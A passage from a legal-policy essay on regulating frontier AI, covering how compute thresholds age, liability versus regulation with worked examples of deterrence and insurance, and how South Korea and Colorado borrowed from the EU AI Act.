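The harm a model can do depends on the task, who asks for it and the safeguards around the model, and a time horizon measures none of these. A model that saves a poisoner ten minutes of skilled work may be more dangerous than one that can do a month of bookkeeping. The 50% success rate is also hard to translate into risk, because a rate that would be far too low for a surgeon would be enough for a hacker who can try again.

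METR's tasks are mostly about software, and progress there may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

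Still, breaking into a computer system is a software task, often a long one, so METR's trend is a rough but relevant warning about hacking, the risk that currently worries the Commission and California most. The trend is much less useful to a regulator for assessing emotional dependence on chatbots or help with biological weapons.

### How compute thresholds age

A compute threshold is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and developers can apply it before they start training. Its weakness is that it uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

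Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued after EU negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023, the compute needed t months later to match a model at the threshold would be:

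10^25 × 2^(−t/8)

After 36 months the result is about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold. In December 2026, a developer could therefore train a model that matched the ones the negotiators had in mind without the Act presuming that it carried systemic risk.

Meanwhile the largest training runs have grown, so the same figure also catches models well behind the frontier. This makes it hard to say whether the Commission should raise or lower it. The Act links systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which suggests a higher threshold as the frontier advances. But a model that could have helped someone make a pathogen in 2023 is still as dangerous now that newer models are better at it, which suggests a lower one. Under the Act, the Commission must consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but the Act doesn't resolve this conflict.

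Computing at the time of use causes a different problem. Developers and users can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by running many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a model breaks into a certain server in one attempt out of ten, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − 0.9^k

At least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty succeeds more than 99% of the time. None of those attempts adds to the training compute. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. That model stays below the EU and California thresholds however long its users let it work. California's statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), but not the computing used to answer users.

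Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that the number only determines who has to examine a model closely, and that the Commission can exempt models above it and include models below it. Benchmark scores would make a worse trigger, because a company does not know them until after training and might have a reason to score badly. These are good reasons to keep a threshold as a first filter, but poor reasons to leave it unchanged for years. By late 2026, neither the EU nor California had changed its figure.

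### Updating the details

Governments have several ways to change what a law requires in practice without passing a new one.

| Tool | Who writes it | Approximate time | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, for example on the threshold | Commission | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | All developers covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts | Nine months for the first version | Nobody directly; signatories commit to it |
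| Guidance, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Regulator or standards committee | Yearly in China | Nobody, though it indicates what officials expect |
| Agency rule | Agency | Four to seven months for recent Chinese measures; often more than a year in the United States | Everyone covered |
| Expert evidence at trial | Each side's witnesses | Current on the day they testify | Only the parties, through the judgment |

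Regulatory tools that can be adopted quickly generally bind fewer people. China's agencies are the exception. They can quickly issue rules that bind many people, partly because companies there cannot ask a court to strike down a departmental rule. An American agency has to publish a proposal, respond to comments and then often defend the rule in court. This takes time, but it also gives companies and the public a way to get a bad rule removed.

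California has less room to update its law. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the statute's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Expert witnesses can describe safety techniques that did not exist when legislators voted, but the jury must decide what was reasonable when the company acted. In a 2028 trial about a 2025 conversation, the jury would consider the safeguards available in 2025, and the company may have retired the model by then. The verdict would compensate the family and might make developers more careful in general, but they would learn little from it about the model they are about to release.

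Codes and guidance could partly offset this delay. Kaplow observes that a standard works almost like a rule once everyone knows which evidence a judge will rely on, such as a recent government study. If courts treated the EU's Code of Practice or a similar document as strong evidence of reasonable care, developers would not have to wait for a precedent. Its drafters could revise it far more often than appeals courts decide cases. Judges would still need to be free to find an outdated code inadequate, as Learned Hand found the tugboat industry's customary practices inadequate.

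Supporters of the EU's approach similarly answer the charge of slowness by arguing that legislators do not have to predict each risk, because a duty to evaluate a model for systemic risks can cover one that nobody had described in 2024. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* criticises both the AI Act's breadth and American proposals to block state AI laws. It favours a few narrow procedural safeguards within existing law, such as thorough documentation and clear accountability. Duties like these should go out of date slowly, because a company can document any model.

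The most adaptable arrangement for frontier models is probably a broad duty that already applies, a regulator that can revise the details, and courts that can still find those details too weak. The EU's general-purpose chapter comes closest, though its Code is voluntary. California imposes a broad duty to write and follow a plan, but no official can demand a better one. China issues binding rules fastest, but so far it has done so mainly for chatbots and content, leaving frontier risks to a voluntary framework. American courts can apply the duty of care to any new model, but they have taken too long to tell developers what it requires. These differences depend on who has the power to update the details, and a common-law legislature could give a regulator that power as easily as the EU did.

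The regulator also has to know which tests to require. Kinniment and colleagues say in their full title that the capabilities they study are "getting harder to measure". A power to revise test requirements every few months is of little use if the newest models already pass every test officials can find.

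## Harms too large or too rare for lawsuits

A duty of care that keeps pace with frontier models may still fail to prevent a disaster if the company responsible could never pay for the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) set out a now-standard way to decide which risks to leave to lawsuits and which to regulate, based on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought societies were broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to put direct controls on serious hazards to health and the environment.

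### The four factors applied to a frontier developer

Liability has the advantage of leaving the choice of precautions to developers, who know their models best. But nobody yet understands some of the worst risks well, including loss of control. Liability can discourage a company from studying these risks, whereas a regulator can order it to test for them. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a test result revealing a danger also helps to prove that the company knew about it. That can expose the company to punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim to punish the wrongdoer.

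Developers' limited ability to pay is a much clearer reason to favour regulation. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). No developer could compensate for a pandemic that its model had helped someone start. Even a high market value would be of limited help, because it consists largely of expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out.

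The case for regulation is also stronger when a harm may never lead to a lawsuit. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) observes that if a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. Chatbot cases are easier to bring because the user's family usually has a record of the conversation.

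Liability is, in principle, cheaper to run than regulation, because courts spend money only after harm occurs, while a regulator must pay its inspectors every year. But there are so few frontier developers that inspecting them would cost little compared with the harms in question, so running costs are probably the least important factor.

### A precaution that the developer will not buy

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $50 million. That $50 million reduction exceeds the $20 million cost, so the Hand formula would require the precaution.

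Now suppose the developer has $10 billion to lose. It can't lose more than that, however bad the disaster, so its own expected loss falls only from $10 million to $5 million. It would spend $20 million to save $5 million, so it does not act.

More generally, a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes, up to its assets, will take a precaution only if:

A × q × (reduction in probability) > cost of the precaution

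A is the amount the developer stands to lose, capped at the size of the harm, and q is the chance that the victims sue and win. The developer in the example needs at least $40 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth its cost if victims always sue and win, and $80 billion if they do so half the time.

The richest developers could pass that test, but they would fail it for a larger disaster. If the harm were $10 trillion, the same reduction in probability would be worth $5 billion a year to society. A company with $1 trillion to lose would spend at most $500 million a year on it.

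### Negligence can work better than strict liability

The example assumes strict liability. Under negligence, taking the precaution could free the developer from liability altogether. The developer would then save $10 million instead of $5 million, and would need only $20 billion at stake to justify the precaution. That is still more than a developer with $10 billion has to lose.

Ramakrishnan uses this point to argue against proposals for strict liability. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule, the developer might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care by choosing the safer release.

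Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety regimes to prevent a $200 billion harm. The table shows the costs under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of harm | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
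| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The developer chooses the basic regime, although society would do best with the comprehensive one. Negligence would change the developer's choice if a court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But a court applying the Hand formula would require the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, and the developer would do better to keep the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt even the strictest regime, but on these figures it does so only if managers fear bankruptcy more than its expected cost justifies.

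The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a second disaster more likely. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose, so it might rush to release a more profitable model before the court rules.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger harm, one it could never have paid for, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

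In the $100 billion example, the developer cannot pay for $90 billion of the harm. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster each year, victims' expected unrecoverable harm is $90 million a year. Suppose the same weakness in the model also causes a small accident about once every ten years. Punitive damages of $900 million per accident would cost the developer an average of $90 million a year. If the precaution halves both risks, it saves the developer $45 million a year in punitive damages and $5 million in ordinary liability. This total equals society's gain of $50 million, so the developer now takes the precaution.

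The scheme depends on small accidents being fairly common. If they happened once a century, the damages for each would have to be $9 billion, nearly everything the developer has. Weil concedes that the scheme would work poorly if decision-makers expected such accidents to be rare. It also depends on precautions against small accidents reducing the risk of a disaster, because a developer might fix the small fault and leave the large danger untouched. Weil therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked. A jury would have to estimate that link and the probability of a disaster that has never occurred.

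American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's safety. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A punitive award of $900 million would therefore normally require about $100 million in compensation, and a near miss would not cause that much harm.

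Legal tradition matters to this proposal because civil-law courts generally award compensation and leave punishment to criminal law. In 1992 Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of a California judgment. China is a partial exception, since its Civil Code allows punitive damages against a seller who sells a product they know is defective, if it kills someone or seriously damages their health.

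### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The required cover would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026). Insurance could close the gap in the worked example. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would save $50 million a year if the developer took the precaution, so it could offer a discount of more than $20 million and still save money. But insurance is unlikely to work unless the law makes the developer liable, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert group on frontier models.

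Nobody currently sells enough insurance to cover a $100 billion harm. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, or 0.3% of that amount, according to CSIS's think-tank report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Specialist AI policies go up to $25–50 million per customer, and more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what the insurance market can cover. Requiring insurance against a $100 billion harm would therefore amount to a ban for most developers, unless governments or the industry created a new source of cover.

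Nuclear law offers a model. Under the international conventions on nuclear accidents, the operator of a plant is strictly liable. Victims can claim only against the operator, so they do not have to work out whether the reactor's designer or a supplier was at fault. Most countries cap the operator's liability in return, and require the operator to insure up to a fixed amount.

The United States gets a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large reactor has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

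A cap on liability weakens deterrence, as bankruptcy does. If a developer's liability stopped at $16 billion, the precaution in the example would save it $8 million a year, well short of the $20 million cost. Nuclear safety does not rely on that incentive, because regulators license and inspect the plants. The cap is not a product of legal tradition either, since France limits a nuclear operator's liability, as the United States does, while Germany and Japan, also civil-law countries, do not. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government had to support the operator so that it could pay compensation.

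In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill with two of the three features of nuclear liability law. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy $1 billion of property. Businesses that use the models would be exempt, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract. But the developers' liability would have no cap.

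The bill's supporters make a strong argument that a victim can't easily prove a careless decision inside a secretive laboratory. Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer could still try to prove that it had been careful, so it would have some incentive to take care. For harms too large for the developer to pay for, that seems better than strict liability alone.

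CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether taxpayers should support a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines or energy. Tran also stresses that AI harms cross borders more easily than national compensation schemes do. An American fund might compensate victims in the United States but leave those abroad to sue.

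### Would insurers make developers safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt it, mainly because of what happened with cyber insurance. Companies concealed many cyberattacks, so insurers lacked reliable data, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught them by surprise. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. They also supplied lawyers who sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the findings came out in court.

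Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, replies that cyber insurers have learned from this. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require particular security measures. An insurer can also test an AI model directly, which is much cheaper than staging a nuclear accident. Even a crude premium based on how widely a company deploys its models would make rapid expansion more expensive.

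Trout's most impressive figures come from workplaces. After American states made employers liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. That record is less reassuring for frontier AI, because factories had enough accidents for insurers to learn from. The nuclear industry is a closer comparison. Serious incidents there fell more than tenfold, but public regulators were inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed.

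Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a narrow insurance requirement, limited to a few major developers and the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, would cover them all. It would therefore gain from safety research, because the research would help its own customers more than its competitors' customers. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, because the subsidiary would have little power to refuse its parent.

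Broader strict liability could cost more than it is worth. Geistfeld notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance. If developers also had to insure those people's injuries, customers would pay twice for much of the same protection. This is a good reason to limit any insurance requirement to catastrophes.

### The regulator can choose the wrong precaution

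A regulator can order a developer to act even if the developer is insolvent or no victim sues, but it needs to know what to order. Suppose officials require the $20 million precaution without knowing whether it works. If it works, it prevents $50 million of expected harm each year, and if it doesn't, it prevents none. The requirement is worthwhile only if the chance that it works is more than 40%.

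That test may be hard for frontier safeguards to meet. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on how to make AI systems safer beyond general ideas such as audits and testing, and acknowledge that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. A mistaken rule also applies to every developer, so ten developers would together waste $200 million a year, and might neglect better safeguards because their engineers were busy complying. Under liability, each developer could try a different approach.

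Governments have misjudged rare disasters before. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. Trout says only the insurers' estimate turned out to be right to within an order of magnitude. A regulator using the government's estimate would have valued a safety measure at one-fiftieth of what the insurers' estimate implied.

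Officials can also be too cautious. Ramakrishnan, criticising strict liability, argues that an openly available model that finds security flaws might help some criminals but help defenders even more. A regulator whom the public blames only for disasters might still block it. This error would be especially likely if regulators could stop releases, a power Senate negotiators have discussed, because nobody would see the attacks that the blocked model could have prevented.

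Ramakrishnan has nonetheless moved towards regulation. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 they were emerging, and Ramakrishnan called for a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, with independent experts checking the work. Officials need to know less to impose a duty to investigate than to write a list of approved safeguards, and the findings would help them write better rules later.

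### Why economists recommend using both

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that the regulator does not know each company's risk and that liability does not reach every company that causes harm. In this model, if only one system is used, either could be the better choice, but using both is generally best.

Suppose two developers look alike to a regulator, but one has a much more dangerous model. A $20 million safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm at the dangerous developer and $5 million at the other. Requiring it from both would prevent $55 million of harm for $40 million, a net gain of $15 million. If the dangerous developer could pay for the harm and expected its victims to sue, liability would lead only that developer to buy the safeguard, for a larger net gain of $30 million. The regulator could then require the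 precautions that every developer needs and leave the rest to liability.

In 1990 Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave another reason to combine liability with regulation. Companies do not know exactly what a court will later consider reasonable, so some spend too much on safety and others too little. A regulatory minimum can raise precautions where this uncertainty would leave them too low. Kolstad and colleagues found that the regulator should set that minimum lower when companies also face liability than when regulation is used alone.

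There is a good argument for setting only a modest minimum standard of care for chatbots that might give bad medical advice, because an injured user can sue and the developer can usually pay. Liability adds much less when the harm is help with a biological weapon, so the minimum has to be closer to the full level of care that society wants.

### How breach and compliance count in court

The combination of regulation and lawsuits also depends on how courts treat the regulatory rules. In both traditions, a breach of those rules can help the victim's case, but compliance is not normally a complete defense.

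| Legal system | If the company broke a safety rule | If it complied |
|---|---|---|
| Most US states | Unexcused breach of a protective statute can establish carelessness; California presumes it | Evidence of care, but a jury can ask for more |
| England | Breach of workplace safety regulations no longer gives a separate claim in most cases, but can be evidence of negligence | Evidence of care, not conclusive |
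| Germany | Breach of a protective statute is a separate ground for liability, though fault is still necessary | Usually a minimum; courts can require further precautions |
| France | Breach can itself be a fault | An official permit does not normally defeat a victim's claim |
| China | Breach can support a finding of fault | The Hangzhou court counted the chatbot's security filing in the company's favour |

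These differences do not always follow legal tradition. California and Germany both give a protective statute considerable force in a private lawsuit, while England has restricted the use of such statutes in claims over workplace accidents. In all three, the victim must still connect the breach to the harm. For example, a developer that missed a reporting deadline did not necessarily cause an attack that happened the week before.

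Legislatures can change how breaking or complying with a safety rule affects liability. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a proposed American act on AI liability that would treat a product that broke a safety statute as defective in its instructions or warnings, with respect to the risks the statute addressed. The EU also has rules that connect safety breaches to proof of a defect.

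An Illinois bill, SB 3444, takes the opposite approach. It would exempt a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The bill would remove liability for some of the harms that are already hardest to deter. The developer in the worked example could eliminate its $10 million expected loss by publishing the two documents. After that, the precaution would not save it any money.

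In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different measure, supported by Anthropic and OpenAI, that requires outside safety audits (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). An audit would be a better basis for a defence than a published plan, especially if the auditor had to judge the safeguards themselves. Even then, a partial defence would be safer than a full one. Under a partial defence, the court could presume that an audited developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. Under a full defence, the law could demand no more than the regulatory minimum, even if that minimum were low.

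## What happened when others borrowed from the EU AI Act

South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil, Canada and Colorado all took ideas from the EU AI Act, in some cases while it was still a draft. Lawyers call a rule or concept copied from another legal system a "legal transplant". If legal tradition strongly shapes safety rules, ideas from the Act should take hold more easily in civil-law countries than in common-law ones.

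### Do legal rules travel?

In *Legal Transplants* (1974), Alan Watson, a Scottish historian of Roman law, argued that borrowing is the main way law changes, and that rules move easily even between societies with little in common. For example, under the ancient Mesopotamian laws of Eshnunna, if one man's ox gored another's to death, the owners shared the price of the living ox and the carcass. The Book of Exodus has almost the same rule.

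Pierre Legrand replied in 1997, in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"*, that a rule includes both its words and the meaning local lawyers give them, which depends on their training and assumptions. Another country can therefore borrow at best "a meaningless form of words", and its own lawyers supply a new meaning.

Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist, took a different view in *Legal Irritants* in 1998. An EU directive had recently brought "good faith", which is central to German contract law, into British consumer contracts. Teubner expected the idea to unsettle the law around it and set off unplanned changes, rather than be absorbed or rejected by British law.

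Watson, Legrand and Teubner argued mostly from examples. In 2003 Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard looked for a pattern across 49 countries. They called a borrowing country "receptive" if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. They then compared ratings of each country's legal institutions, including its courts and its protection against corruption. Unreceptive borrowers had lower ratings, and how a country had received its law mattered more than which legal family the law came from.

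That study covers whole legal systems, many of them imported in colonial times, so it is weak evidence about a single AI statute. Still, it suggests that an AI law should last longer where legislators adapted it or local lawyers already understood its concepts. Three other predictions could all be true alongside this one. Watson's argument implies that AI laws should spread quickly, largely regardless of legal family. Legrand's implies that the same terms should produce different duties in different countries, and Teubner's that they should disturb neighbouring areas of law.

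### Why South Korea copied the EU

South Korea seemed likely to borrow from the EU AI Act because its civil code descends from Germany's and its officials had studied the EU's proposal since 2021. The National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to 이 (2026), *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

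Park attributes the choice mainly to the science ministry's ambitions. Its AI division grew out of the old communications ministry, which began as a postal agency and gradually extended its reach to telecoms, internet providers and digital platforms. A horizontal law would give the division a role in every industry, while separate rules would leave hospital AI to health officials and bank AI to financial officials. The ministry also wanted a law quickly, because the Korean public and media tend to blame the government when an accident happens in a field that has no law.

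Civil society groups and progressive legislators in South Korea wanted EU-style protections. They had opposed an earlier bill, which lapsed in 2024, that would have allowed new AI products first and regulated them later. The ministry therefore combined industry support and regulation in one act to give each side something. The Assembly's science committee was poorly placed to improve the draft. It also handles broadcasting, which is much more bitterly contested, and 11 of its 20 members were former journalists. The chair of another committee said legislators should pass the bill and fix any unfinished parts later.

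Park was involved in some of the events in this account, having advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and later worked with the presidential council that criticised the act. The ministry says it was balancing the promotion and regulation of AI. Neither explanation has much to do with the civil code.

South Korea borrowed selectively. Its act bans no AI practices, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Its main category covers AI that is likely to have a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as hiring, lending, medical devices and drinking water. Earlier bills called this "high-risk" AI, as the EU does. In November 2024 the science committee changed the term to "high-impact", which Park traces to Canada's bill, which died six weeks after the change.

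### How the act came to protect employers

Suppose a developer sells a hiring tool through a start-up to a company, which uses it to reject a job applicant. The EU AI Act gives the developer and the hiring company duties that protect the applicant. South Korea's act instead requires "AI business operators" to protect "users", which it defines as those who receive an AI product or service. The ministry's guidelines treat the hiring company as a user.

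| Person or company | EU AI Act | South Korea's act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the hiring tool | Must protect applicants | Must protect the hiring company |
| Start-up that resells it | Has lighter duties, such as checking the CE mark | Must protect the hiring company |
| Hiring company | Must protect applicants | A user, whom the other two must protect |
| Job applicant | Protected | Mostly unprotected |

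The ministry read the law this way because imposing the full set of duties on every business that used high-impact AI would have burdened companies in nearly every industry. Legislators were already calling for a delay, and the ministry did not want to reopen the statute. It therefore moved the duties from the businesses using AI to the companies selling it. Sellers often have no contact with the people the AI affects, so protecting the sellers' customers was easier to administer.

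The applicant gets little in return. Operators must "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effect on people's basic rights, but they face no penalty for failing to do so. The guidelines also count hiring as high-impact only if the process is fully automated. In January 2026 the ministry said that hardly anything except highly autonomous cars currently qualified as high-impact. (South Korea's data protection law separately lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision.)

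The ministry's reading also produced some odd duties. A small reseller has to help monitor hiring decisions it never sees, and to assess effects on applicants by imagining how its customers might use the tool. Developers must train the companies that use their systems, which is hardly possible if they have published a model for anyone to download. The guidelines also recommend considering affected people, although the statute mostly mentions users. Park thinks a court could reject the ministry's reading, because the guidelines do not bind judges and an "AI use business operator" sounds much more like a company that uses AI than one that sells it.

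The history of the word "user" strongly supports Legrand's argument. The Commission's 2021 draft called the hiring company a "user" but gave it duties towards other people. The EU later changed the word to "deployer". In South Korea, "user" came to mean the party whom others must protect, as it does in telecoms law. Park suspects that a telecoms regulator found this meaning natural, since phone companies have power over their customers. But AI developers often have less power than the hospitals and railways that buy from them.

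Some evidence also supports Teubner. Consumer law normally protects people who subscribe to a chatbot, so the act now overlaps with Korean rules on online sales. But the original meaning changed even though the two countries share a civil-law background, and the change came from a ministry's guidelines rather than from judges.

### The frontier rule and the repairs

Article 32 of the Korean act covers frontier AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold and ten times the EU's. The ministry's decree limits the article to those that also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad, significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for accidents and report the results to the ministry.

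Park traces part of this article to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. South Korea therefore took material from two North American bills that never became law and put it into an act modelled on the EU's. This process does not fit well into a sharp division between civil-law and common-law legislation.

The ministry left the frontier duties largely as legislators had intended, probably because few companies had any reason to object. In spring 2026 no Korean model had reached the threshold, and probably only a few American ones had. The fine of 30 million won is unlikely to worry their developers, since a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every half-minute. The ministry's power to order a company to correct or suspend its conduct is a more serious threat, but the government has promised a one-year grace period in which it will impose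 no fines and investigate only serious cases, such as deaths.

South Korea began working to fix its act almost immediately. The presidential council told the ministry to replace "users" with "affected persons" and to divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and businesses that use AI. A study group of about 50 people started work in March 2026, and 이 reports that a smaller group began drafting amendments in September. The ministry hoped to amend the act in the fourth quarter. Where members disagree sharply, the agency running the process may offer alternative versions of an article.

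Legislators are already proposing changes to South Korea's AI Basic Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security. Another would divide labelling duties roughly as the EU does, with developers adding machine-readable marks and service providers adding visible ones.

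The amendments passed so far deal mostly with promoting AI, which has proved easier than deciding whom the law protects. Under one in force since July, public bodies are asked to consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported another on sharing training data from government projects.

Companies remain confused. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about the transparency duties (조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). In mid-November critics were still complaining that nobody could tell who owed which duty (김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The government has nonetheless decided to keep the act as its foundation. On 6 November its AI strategy committee adopted a policy of amending the act and other existing laws before writing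 new ones, with a separate law for defence and security (김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

### Colorado joins risk tiers to reasonable care

Colorado's first AI statute, SB 24-205, combined a European category of "high-risk" systems with the central standard of common-law negligence. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024.

Under Colorado's law, a system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. National Law Review (2026) compares this definition to the EU AI Act. The borrowing was partly indirect, since much of the text came from a Connecticut bill that failed the same year. Colorado also followed the EU in giving separate duties to developers and to "deployers", the businesses that use a system. Both had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from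 known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact.

A deployer also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact. If a company followed these procedures, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise. The EU's presumption of conformity works similarly but depends on technical standards, and Colorado had no equivalent of the European bodies that write them.

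Colorado's statute also didn't allow private lawsuits, which courts usually use to define reasonable care. Only the attorney general could sue, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general could also write rules, but had adopted none by April 2026. Colorado had borrowed a vague duty from common law and a compliance system from civil law, without the institutions that make either precise.

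### From reservations to repeal

State leaders wanted changes from the beginning. Polis expressed "reservations" when signing the bill, and in June 2024 he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor said they intended to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser were among those asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. A special session that August delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but did not change the duties.

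xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues, among other things, that the statute was too vague to be constitutional. According to the complaint, nobody could tell when an AI system became a "substantial factor" in a decision, or how far back "historical discrimination" went. It also describes "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" as "undefined and uncertain".

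A common-law lawyer may find the last objection surprising, because American juries apply those words every day. The Supreme Court also rejected a vagueness challenge to the main federal antitrust law in *Nash v United States* (1913), noting that people must often judge a question of degree correctly to stay within the law. xAI had a better argument about algorithmic discrimination, because the statute defined it with unusual exceptions. The company could also fairly point out that the only official who could enforce the vague words would also decide what they meant. No court has ruled on these points.

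The Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's AI rules. The department argued that the statute forced companies to discriminate by race and sex to avoid unequal outcomes, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* reports. It objected to what the law required, and could have raised the same objection to a single sentence in an ordinary civil rights statute.

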